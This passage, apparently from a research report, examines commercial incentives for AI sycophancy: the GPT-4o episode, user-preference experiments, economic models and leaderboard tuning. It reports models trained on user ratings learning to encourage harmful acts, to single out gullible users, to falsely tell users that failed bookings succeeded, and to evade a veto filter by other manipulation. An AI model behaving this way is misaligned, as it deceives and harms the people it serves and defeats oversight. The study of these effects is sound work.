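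This counter-pressure had a limited effect. OpenAI removed the version that had embarrassed it but left hundreds of millions of people with GG. It did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Whatever caused GG's sycophancy, OpenAI tolerated it for the sake of these gains rather than for the flattery itself.

OpenAI later faced pressure both for and against flattery. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. By December, facing stronger competition, Altman was asking staff for "better use of user signals". When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026), and some of them argued that its successor could not replace it. Legal pressure against flattery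 came later, when eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints cite sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to increase engagement and dependency.

### An experiment with simulated users

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the GPT-4o episode can't isolate the effect of training on user feedback. An experiment published a few months earlier came closer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

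The researchers trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad and doesn't need the paired comparisons that DPO uses. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest model and trained it on those with especially good or bad ratings. They stopped when the ratings no longer improved.

The experiments used four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. In the second, users asked for advice about a harmful step they were considering. In the third, a booking service's tool failed, and users couldn't see that it had. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

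The original model behaved well in most of these conversations, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in the therapy setting and to endorse even extreme political views. It also left out the risks when giving advice, and told users of the booking service that failed bookings had succeeded. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour increase in larger models too, including Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters.

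At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. Since that is unrealistic for therapy, Williams and colleagues also trained models with a mixed population. Most users rewarded sound advice, while a minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while it treated everyone else properly. It could recognise them even without an explicit statement that they were gullible.

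A launch A/B test that reports only overall figures would probably not detect that a model misbehaves with 2% of users. The average over all users would hardly change, and it might even seem to improve, because the affected users give thumbs-ups.

### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This made little difference in the therapy setting, even when safety data accounted for up to three-quarters of the total.

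They then had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples. Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the obvious harm, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking service, vetoes stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. It instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

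Standard tests did not reliably reveal any of this. On the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues, the trained models often scored no worse than the original, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. Adding safety data improved some scores without making the therapy chatbot safer, so a developer who relied on those scores would have wrongly concluded that it was safer.

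These results show what optimising for user approval can do when little opposes it, but not how often this happens in commercial products. User feedback was the only reward in the main experiments, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined it with other rewards. Meta's most visible problem was a chatbot that kept saying goodbye. The researchers also chose what the simulated users would reward, and they acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. They simulated users because repeatedly deploying such models to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

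### Later tests

A later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), complicates the result about safeguards. It uses similar political and advice settings and rates how exploitable each user appears, based on how entrenched the user's ideology seems in the political setting and how much the user seems to want validation in the advice setting. Its main finding is that safety training can reduce or increase the harmful behaviour the model learns, depending on the design of the setting. A safeguard that fails in one simulation may therefore work in another.

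*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with real people. It used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries had given to answers to their own prompts. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and another adapted to each person. Two years after the original ratings, 530 of the same people talked to four models without knowing which was which: the two trained versions, the original model without this training, and a model that had only received a description of them.

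In one study, people preferred the two models trained on ratings, which were also more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Adapting a model to each user added surprisingly little satisfaction beyond what training on everyone's ratings achieved. Nobody in the study was trying to retain customers, so ratings from ordinary users can increase sycophancy without a commercial motive. A company that trains on such ratings because satisfied users return would get the same side effect.

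Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but they predicted individual choices poorly, raised different topics, and were more influenced by where an answer appeared on the screen. Their conversations also developed differently over several turns. This supports the general direction of Williams and colleagues' results more than the details, such as the finding about the vulnerable 2%, which depends heavily on how individual users respond.

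In PRISM-X, people in 2023 rated answers from 21 models, 12 of them commercial. The trained models may therefore have inherited some of their added sycophancy from those assistants, as open models can.

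## Whether users reward sycophancy

The commercial explanation works only if customers prefer sycophantic models or would leave if a model stopped flattering them. Otherwise, a company would lose nothing by building a candid chatbot. Two large experiments from 2026 seem to have conflicting results on this. In one, people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the other, people liked a chatbot slightly less when researchers made it more sycophantic.

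### Advice after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Several of the researchers had also worked on ELEPHANT.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from Reddit. In one dispute, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Some participants read a reply that defended the person, and others read one that agreed with Reddit's verdict. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

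After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the written scenarios, where participants also wrote a message to the other person. In that message, 75% apologised or admitted fault after the critical reply, compared with 50% after the sycophantic one.

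People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the live chat, their average rating of how likely they were to use the chatbot again was 13% higher, or about 0.6 points out of seven. Few seem to have knowingly rewarded flattery. In written comments, 7% of people who used the sycophantic version called it objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% who said this of the critical version.

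Cheng and colleagues also tested eleven models and report that these affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". That figure is a gap in percentage points. In a preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the counts for requests for advice. Among replies that took a clear side, the models endorsed the user's action 87% of the time on average and humans 39%, a difference of 48 points. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did, whereas a 49% relative increase would have put them at 58%.

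These rates leave out the majority of replies, which took no clear side. If we include them, about 25% of the models' replies and 12% of the humans' contain explicit endorsement. The ratio is still about two to one, but the gap shrinks to 13 points.

The bigger problem for the commercial explanation is that the live chat didn't compare the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The sycophantic chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The other was instructed to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. So the experiment shows that people prefer a chatbot that always defends them to one that always finds them at fault, but they might not prefer it to one that gives an honest opinion.

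The sycophantic version was about as flattering as commercial models. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations, they endorsed users at similar or only slightly different rates. The experiment is therefore evidence about what a company might lose by making its model much less sycophantic than usual, but not about what it might gain by making it more sycophantic.

### Advice on thirty decisions

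Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested the effects of sycophancy above the usual level. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten tasks from a set of thirty. The tasks included sharing three dollars with a stranger, dividing money between savings and an investment fund, estimating a tax bill and judging an economic policy.

Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some tasks they then decided without help, and for others they chatted with one of two chatbots for a few minutes before deciding. The baseline chatbot had a prompt meant to imitate products like ChatGPT. The more sycophantic chatbot had the same prompt plus an instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Half of the chats used GPT-4o and half GPT-5.2.

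The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The figure for the other chatbot was 77%.

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict how a sycophantic chatbot would affect people's decisions, and 82% expected it to push people with opposite leanings further apart. The baseline chatbot instead brought their decisions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on the distance between the two groups.

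One possible reason is that people who know that chatbots flatter them discount the flattery and learn from the rest of the response. The more sycophantic chatbot gave them less to learn from because it mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often.

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and chose whether to use the same one or a different one for a later conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for 1% of participants, so everyone had some reason to choose honestly. The table shows how the ratings and choices changed with extra sycophancy and, for comparison, with a newer model.

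| Measure | Average | More sycophantic prompt | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Chose the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

Extra sycophancy slightly lowered all three measures. The first two effects are statistically significant at the 5% level, but the effect on reuse only at the 10% level, with a margin of error that runs from roughly no change to a fall of three points. We therefore can't be confident that extra sycophancy makes people less likely to reuse a chatbot, but the result rules out a strong preference for it in these tasks. A company that wanted people to choose its chatbot again would have gained much more by improving the model.

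The tasks may have made flattery less appealing than usual, because many offered a bonus for a good decision and few gave people much reason to defend their self-image. Participants were also more eager to consult a chatbot about complex problems, and about problems with a correct answer, than about moral ones. Someone who has just fallen out with a friend may want something different from a chatbot.

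### What companies supply

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether companies are making their models more sycophantic. They sent 60 opening messages, covering both leanings for every task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and on average each agreed with and flattered users.

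The earliest few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024, however, the share of supporting arguments has fallen by only 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The reported p-value of 0.77 implies a margin of error from a fall of about 1.8 points a year to a rise of about 1.3, so a rapid increase is unlikely.

This survey measures only how one-sided a model's first reply is when someone asks for help with a decision, so a model could score well and still be sycophantic by giving in to objections or excusing bad behaviour. The researchers also used their own system prompt, whereas companies add prompts and memory features that may make their products more or less flattering. About 27% of replies contained no arguments on either side. The researchers scored these as balanced, which may hide some differences between models.

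Even so, the survey is evidence that companies supply less sycophancy than they could. A short instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 more sycophantic than any of the 102 models, so companies could easily sell more sycophantic chatbots than they do.

It is less clear why the level has stayed where it is. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have matched their models to what users like. But companies also use similar training methods, and many train on text from one another's models, so we might see the same stable level even if no company had tried to match it to demand.

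### Demand that rises and then falls

The two experiments are compatible if users prefer a level of sycophancy near the usual one to much more or much less. Cheng and colleagues compared roughly the usual level with constant disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual level with a much higher one. If users do have this preference, they should choose the more sycophantic chatbot in the first experiment and the less sycophantic one in the second. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that existing models may be close to users' "bliss point", the level that users like best.

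In a third experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, well above the 33% expected by chance.

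| What people discussed | Less sycophantic option | More sycophantic option | Which they preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal conflict | Constant disapproval | About the usual level | More sycophantic |
| A personal situation | Neutral or challenging | Active affirmation | More sycophantic, by a small majority |
| Thirty decision tasks | About the usual level | Well above the usual level | Less sycophantic, by a small margin |

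Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral version, so a dislike of criticism can't fully explain their result. People who chose the sycophantic version mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Still, 45% of people chose one of the other two versions, so a company that offered only the sycophantic one would disappoint many customers.

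There is also evidence that a chatbot's appeal in personal conversation peaks at a moderate level of a related trait, which is how strongly it tries to form a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, describing feelings or taking a personal interest. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared five versions of Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly, made by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity. In a month-long trial with 2,028 British adults, participants found the moderately friendly version most appealing. A friendly chatbot can still tell people that they are wrong, so appeal may peak at a different level of sycophancy, or may not peak at all.

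The other explanation for the conflicting results is that people want validation when they discuss personal conflicts but accuracy when they ask about practical matters such as taxes. If so, users might prefer more sycophancy than usual in personal conversations. No experiment has tested the whole range, from constant criticism to extreme flattery, on a single task. Some evidence suggests that the level users like most is above the usual one. In PRISM-X, people preferred models trained on user ratings, which were also more sycophantic, and the flattering GPT-4o update did better in OpenAI's A/B test. But those models also differed from the alternatives in other ways.

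A single peak in user preference would also average over very different people. One of the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues was exasperated that ChatGPT praised a programming question before answering it. Another, who relied on ChatGPT for a startup, tested it with deliberately weak ideas and found that it supported them all. Both would presumably have preferred a blunter model, unlike the isolated or distressed users who went to ChatGPT for affirmation. A company with one default model has to compromise between these groups, but one that adapts its model to each user could flatter some people much more than the average person would like.

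If demand does have a peak, we can say something about the size of the incentive. Close to its highest point, a smooth demand curve looks roughly like this:

$$U(s) = U_{\max} - k(s - s^*)^2$$

Here $U$ is how much people use the product, $s$ is its level of sycophancy, $s^*$ is the level at which use peaks, and $k$ determines how quickly use falls on either side of that peak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company starts at the peak and loses 1% of use if it reduces sycophancy by 10 points. It would then lose 4% with a reduction of 20 points and 9% with a reduction of 30 points.

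Such a company would have no reason to make its model more flattering. Removing a little sycophancy would cost it almost nothing, but removing most of it would be expensive. Demand could therefore sustain sycophancy without increasing it. This supports the milder commercial explanation, that companies notice sycophancy and leave it in, more than the strong one, that they choose it.

The curve relating use to sycophancy doesn't show how the model reached its current level of sycophancy, which may have been an accident of training. If training left a model more sycophantic than the level at which use peaks, the company could increase use by making it less sycophantic.

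### Over several weeks

Users who like sycophancy at first may tire of it over repeated conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a three-week study with 1,364 Americans. Some participants had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics in which the user was doing or considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that automatic approval could do some harm.

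Throughout the study, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful and understanding than other participants found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood by it. They were nearly as willing to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. In the neutral group, the preference for friends and family was 0.37 points larger on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70). A sycophantic product can apparently keep its appeal while making users' social interactions slightly less satisfying.

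In the British trial, by contrast, the appeal of friendliness faded over time. Kirk and colleagues found that in the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the versions, even at the start. The researchers conclude that the short-term preferences commonly used in training overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

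However, people may keep using a model that they enjoy less. Kirk and colleagues distinguish between liking an experience and wanting more of it. Over the four weeks, participants grew sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the friendlier versions, even as they found those versions less engaging. If sycophancy has a similar effect, a company that tracks only satisfaction could underestimate how well sycophancy retains customers.

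Neither trial measured how much people would have used the chatbots by choice. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, dropout did not differ significantly between the three chatbots. This is weak evidence that sycophancy doesn't help retention, because participants earned a ten-dollar bonus for completing all 12 sessions and so had a good reason to stay whichever chatbot they got.

### From stated intentions to paid use

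The 13% increase in Cheng and colleagues' experiments is only indirect evidence about revenue. After a single session about one conflict, participants rated how likely they were to use the chatbot again. They did not have to pay for it or choose it over a rival. A customer who pays for a chatbot for months will also use it for other things, and may care more about whether it writes good code than whether it takes their side in a conflict.

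In a survey before the British trial, a third of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 12% did so weekly or daily. Preferences in such conversations could still matter commercially if people who use AI this way are unusually loyal, but neither experiment shows whether they are.

People's opinions of a chatbot could also change over time. Someone who refuses to apologise after a chatbot defends them may lose a friend, and might then trust the chatbot less. But they may just as easily blame the friend, particularly if they thought the advice was objective. If they blame the friend, the harm would not show up in the company's retention figures.

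Little field data could settle whether users reward sycophancy. Chai retained more users when it selected replies with a model trained on user behaviour, and Meta found that people who gave more hearts were more likely to return, but neither company measured sycophancy. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and others in which conversations tended to continue when the chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. This is a correlation within conversations, and the causation could run in either direction. Endorsement may keep people talking, or people with delusions may talk for longer and give the chatbot more to endorse.

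No company appears to have published an experiment that varied sycophancy alone and followed customers for months, so the long-term commercial value of sycophancy is unknown, at least to outsiders. Short tests measure how much people like a new model when its appeal is greatest. If people tire of flattery the way Kirk and colleagues' participants tired of friendliness, a company that judges new versions on their first week or two could keep choosing flattering ones that bring it little benefit in the long run.

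## What competition between companies does

Competition makes a company more likely to lose users it disappoints, which can increase or reduce sycophancy. If people can switch chatbots easily and can't tell which answers are accurate, they will choose partly by how the answers make them feel, and a company whose model corrects them may lose them to one whose model doesn't. If they check the answers, or hear from others who have, a company can lose them because its model flatters them.

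Suppose, with invented numbers, that endorsing a user's mistake makes the user 2 percentage points more likely to stay if they never discover the mistake, and 18 points less likely if they do. Endorsing mistakes then increases retention as long as users discover fewer than one in ten. If competition makes switching easier, both effects may grow, but the threshold stays the same as long as they grow in proportion. Competition would then strengthen the incentive to endorse mistakes when users discover fewer than one in ten, and the incentive not to when they discover more.

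Users' approval is a poor substitute for checking whether an assistant is reliable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) studied how people rate sycophantic assistants in everyday tasks and concluded that people may not approve of the assistant that is more reliable under pressure. It is unclear whether they disliked that the objective assistant disagreed or how it disagreed. If the problem was how it disagreed, a company could compete by making its assistant disagree more tactfully.

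### Sycophancy when agreement earns nothing

A company may gain from sycophancy even when users don't value agreement. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), the economists Xiaoyu Cheng and Pëllumb Reshidi show this with a mathematical model of a company that wants its product to look reliable.

The company advertises what its AI does best, such as graduate-level mathematics. A user asks about another subject, where the AI is weaker than advertised, without knowing how reliable it is there. Users leave once they are convinced enough that the AI is weaker than advertised, so the company wants each answer to look like it came from an AI as good as the one advertised.

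Suppose a user expects a renovation to cost $50,000 and the AI finds evidence that points to $70,000. The better the evidence, the further the AI's estimate should move toward $70,000. An AI as good as advertised might give its evidence a weight of 0.97 and answer $69,400. The actual AI has weaker evidence, which justifies a weight of only 0.3, so its honest estimate is $56,000. Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's expectation than the honest estimate is, and exaggerated if it is further away.

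The company can't consider each question as it arrives, but through training it can set a rule $r$ that turns honest estimates into answers. Let $T$ be the distance of the honest estimate from the user's expectation (here $6,000) and $r(T)$ the distance of the answer. The user checks the answer with probability $\alpha$, which may depend on how surprising it is, and a check reveals the truth. The company's best rule minimises this loss:

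$$\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_r \,\|\, P_H)}_{\text{imitation}} + \underbrace{D_0\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha(|r(T)|)]}_{\text{exposure}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{2v_H}\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(|r(T)|)\,(r(T)-T)^2\big]}_{\text{distortion}}$$

None of the three terms (imitation, exposure and distortion) rewards agreement with the user. The imitation term measures how much the distribution of the AI's answers, $Q_r$, differs from that of an AI as good as advertised, $P_H$. A weak AI's honest answers cluster around what the user already expected, so answers close to that expectation are a sign of weakness. The exposure term is the penalty from being checked even when the answer is honest. A weaker AI's honest answers tend to land further from the truth, and $D_0$ is the average evidence that each check provides against it. The distortion term is the added penalty when a check exposes an answer that the company's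 rule has moved away from the honest estimate. It is larger when the advertised AI's remaining uncertainty, $v_H$, would be small, because even a small miss then looks suspicious.

If users check every answer at the same rate, the exposure cost is the same whatever the AI answers. Stretching answers slightly away from the user's expectation reduces the imitation cost roughly in proportion to the stretch, while the distortion cost grows with its square. Some exaggeration therefore always pays. With the weights from the renovation example, Cheng and Reshidi's formula gives these answers:

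| Share of answers checked | Distance multiplied by | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | $60,800 |
| A quarter | 1.19 | $57,100 |
| All | 1.06 | $56,400 |

People may accept an answer that matches their expectation but check one that surprises them. Errors in answers near the user's view are then less likely to be found, which gives the company a reason to move answers toward that view. Cheng and Reshidi prove that if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best rule for choosing answers makes at least some of them sycophantic.

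The effect is easiest to calculate when the advertised AI is almost perfect. The company then chooses the distance $y$ that minimises

$$\alpha(|y|)\,\big[v_L + (y-T)^2\big]$$

where $v_L$ is the actual AI's remaining uncertainty. Suppose that the user's uncertainty about the price has a standard deviation of $6,000, and that the user checks 20% of answers that match their expectation, plus another 10 percentage points for every $6,000 of surprise. The best answer is then about $55,250, slightly below the honest $56,000. In a numerical example with the weights 0.3 and 0.97, in which the chance of a check rises from zero to a quarter, Cheng and Reshidi find that the best rule shades about 85% of estimates toward the user's view. It exaggerates the most surprising ones, because beyond a certain point more surprise hardly increases the chance of a check.

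### An older model of conformity

The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in 2006 that a source concerned about its reputation can end up conforming to its audience's beliefs. In their model, the source reports which of two possibilities is true. Suppose the audience thinks one of them is 80% likely. It would expect a perfect source to name that one 80% of the time, but an honest source that is right only 70% of the time to name it 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The weaker source can therefore look better by agreeing with the audience more often.

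Cheng and Reshidi point out that the comparison reverses for numerical estimates. The weaker source's honest answers are too close to what the audience expects, so the same wish to look reliable leads sources to exaggerate. In that case, sycophancy arises only if checking is uneven. Since people ask chatbots for both kinds of answer, both mechanisms could operate.

### What the theory assumes and predicts

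Cheng and Reshidi assume that users know the company's reporting rule, update their beliefs correctly, and begin with the same well-founded expectation as the company. But many of the worst cases of sycophancy involve beliefs with little basis. Their definition also covers only the content of an answer, so it doesn't explain why a chatbot would praise a bad poem. Still, a company could arrive at a rule similar to the one the theory predicts without solving any equations, by repeatedly keeping the versions that users trust.

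The theory predicts that sycophancy varies by topic. It should disappear where the AI is nearly as reliable as advertised. It should also fade where the AI has almost no information, because its honest answers would barely depart from the user's expectation and the company would have to spread them out to make the AI look competent. Between these extremes, if the advertised standard is high enough, sycophancy should be stronger on topics where the AI's remaining uncertainty is large compared with the spread of its honest estimates.

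Cheng and Reshidi cite a study by Çelebi and others in which models adopted a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. That fits the theory, but models' answers about law are probably less certain to begin with, which makes them easier to shift. The theory also predicts that advertising better mathematics results should increase sycophancy about law even if the AI's knowledge of law stays the same, which explanations based on raters' preferences give no reason to expect. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024, although advertised abilities rose greatly. This isn't a clean test, because models also improved on ordinary topics.

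### GPT-5 and the demand for warmth

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it faced a choice between reducing sycophancy and keeping users happier. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the new model to score lower on a measure of sycophancy. On a fixed set of test messages, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

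In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues confirmed the direction of the change in ChatGPT itself. They had another model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns, and research assistants graded the replies. GPT-4o produced about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and bad advice. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn.

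When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, some users found the new model cold and protested. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and later explained that some of them preferred its "conversational style and warmth" (OpenAI, 2026). They may have missed its flattery, other things about the model, or both.

The data company Surge AI compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 850 blind conversations on personal subjects. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of them and GPT-5 in 43%. That five-point gap is within the margin of error of about six points, though Surge AI calls it a clear preference. Evaluators noticed sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's, and some preferred GPT-5 because GPT-4o had praised them needlessly. They also found GPT-4o less robotic, so those who preferred it may have done so for that reason rather than for its sycophancy.

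In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Also in October, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could become friendlier again. Users could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

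The memo is direct evidence that competition made OpenAI reconsider the personality of a less sycophantic model. It is weaker evidence that competition brought sycophancy back, because a friendly model can still disagree with users, and one of the personalities OpenAI offered was candid. Advertising could add to the pressure, since it makes each extra visit more valuable.

OpenAI said that complaints about GPT-5 had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Once these controls were available, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although developers could still use it through OpenAI's API. Each day, 0.1% of users had still chosen GPT-4o, but this figure is a poor measure of its appeal because free users could not choose it. According to OpenAI's release notes, a later update, GPT-5.3 Instant, again adjusted tone in response to user feedback.

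Conlon and Schwardmann's survey included OpenAI models up to GPT-5.6 and found a flat trend, which gives no sign that the warmer style made models argue more one-sidedly for what users already thought. But the survey tested models through the API, so it would have missed any increase caused by ChatGPT's personality settings. Kirgis and colleagues found large differences between ChatGPT and the API, even for models that OpenAI presents as equivalent.

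### Leaderboards that run on votes

Companies also compete for rank on Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. Anyone can submit a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine the models' public ranking. A high rank brings prestige even to a developer that charges nothing for its model.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed how far a company might go for a high ranking. In April 2025, Meta advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the model (Willison, 2025). LMArena then said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The experimental version had ranked second, but The Decoder reported that it fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style, including length and formatting. The version that Meta released for free download ranked 32nd, according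 to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

These rankings show that tuning for votes can work, but they don't measure sycophancy. The best measurement comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found that Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 8.6 points in conversations where the user had made a claim.

This can be roughly converted into points on the leaderboard, where a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. If a model always gave the more agreeable answer when two answers differed in agreeableness, and that difference itself caused the gap in votes, the model would gain about 30 points on those conversations. They accounted for at least a quarter of the sampled votes. If the true share is a quarter, the model would gain about 8 points on the whole leaderboard. That is small compared with the differences in ability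 between old and new models, but it could change the order of closely ranked models.

The incentive may be strongest where sycophancy is most dangerous. Winning answers were more agreeable than losing ones, by 7.8 percentage points when the stakes for the user were low and by 16.3 when they were high. However, winning answers were only slightly more likely to contain *inappropriate* agreement.

Companies can amplify a weak preference by choosing among many variants of a model. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some providers privately tested many variants and published only the best. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten variants will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between score and sycophancy were 0.3, a number made up for illustration,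 the top-scoring variant would be about half a standard deviation more sycophantic than the average variant, even if no one had trained for sycophancy.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena tried to separate the substance of answers from their tone by adjusting for emojis and positivity, although it cautions that positive answers may also be better ones. The adjustment also can't detect an answer that endorses a false belief in a sober tone.

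### Companions, assistants and tools for work

If products are less sycophantic when customers can check the answers, we might expect companion apps to be the most sycophantic and coding tools the least, because customers can usually see when code doesn't work. The available data only partly fit this prediction.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared how two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and a general-purpose model, GPT-4.1, responded when users disclosed emotional distress. Character.AI validated users 11 percentage points more often than GPT-4.1 did, while Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Both apps gave much less practical help than GPT-4.1. So although both companies sell companionship, only Character.AI relied more on validation than GPT-4.1 did, and validation is often the right response to distress.

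Sycophancy can vary widely by subject within a single product. Anthropic's figures for Claude, which Willison quotes, show sycophancy in 9% of conversations that sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People can rarely check advice on these two subjects against a clear answer. Anthropic's business model was the same throughout, so it can't explain the gap.

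Selling to professionals doesn't reliably produce a less sycophantic model either. Businesses and software engineers mostly use models through an API. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, the API version of GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as the version in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. But the tests used conversations about delusions and conspiracies, so a business customer might never see the difference.

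If coding tools show low sycophancy, it would be hard to attribute that to demanding customers alone. Because answers to programming problems can be checked automatically, buyers can catch wrong ones and developers can penalise them in training. Yang and colleagues' open models had no paying customers to satisfy, yet they became harder to mislead in mathematics, though not in medicine.

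## Changes to training that reduce sycophancy

Researchers have proposed ways to reduce sycophancy at almost every stage of training. Many sharply reduce the behaviour measured by the researchers' own tests, but the gains often don't carry over to other kinds of sycophancy, and some methods also make the model worse at accepting good evidence.

### Changing the example answers

Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy was already present by the end of instruction tuning, so they recommend starting with the data for pretraining and instruction tuning. They did not test this by retraining a model on cleaner data. Filtering may be hard, because when Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 preference examples most closely associated with capitulation, OLMo 3 still learned to capitulate almost as much as before.

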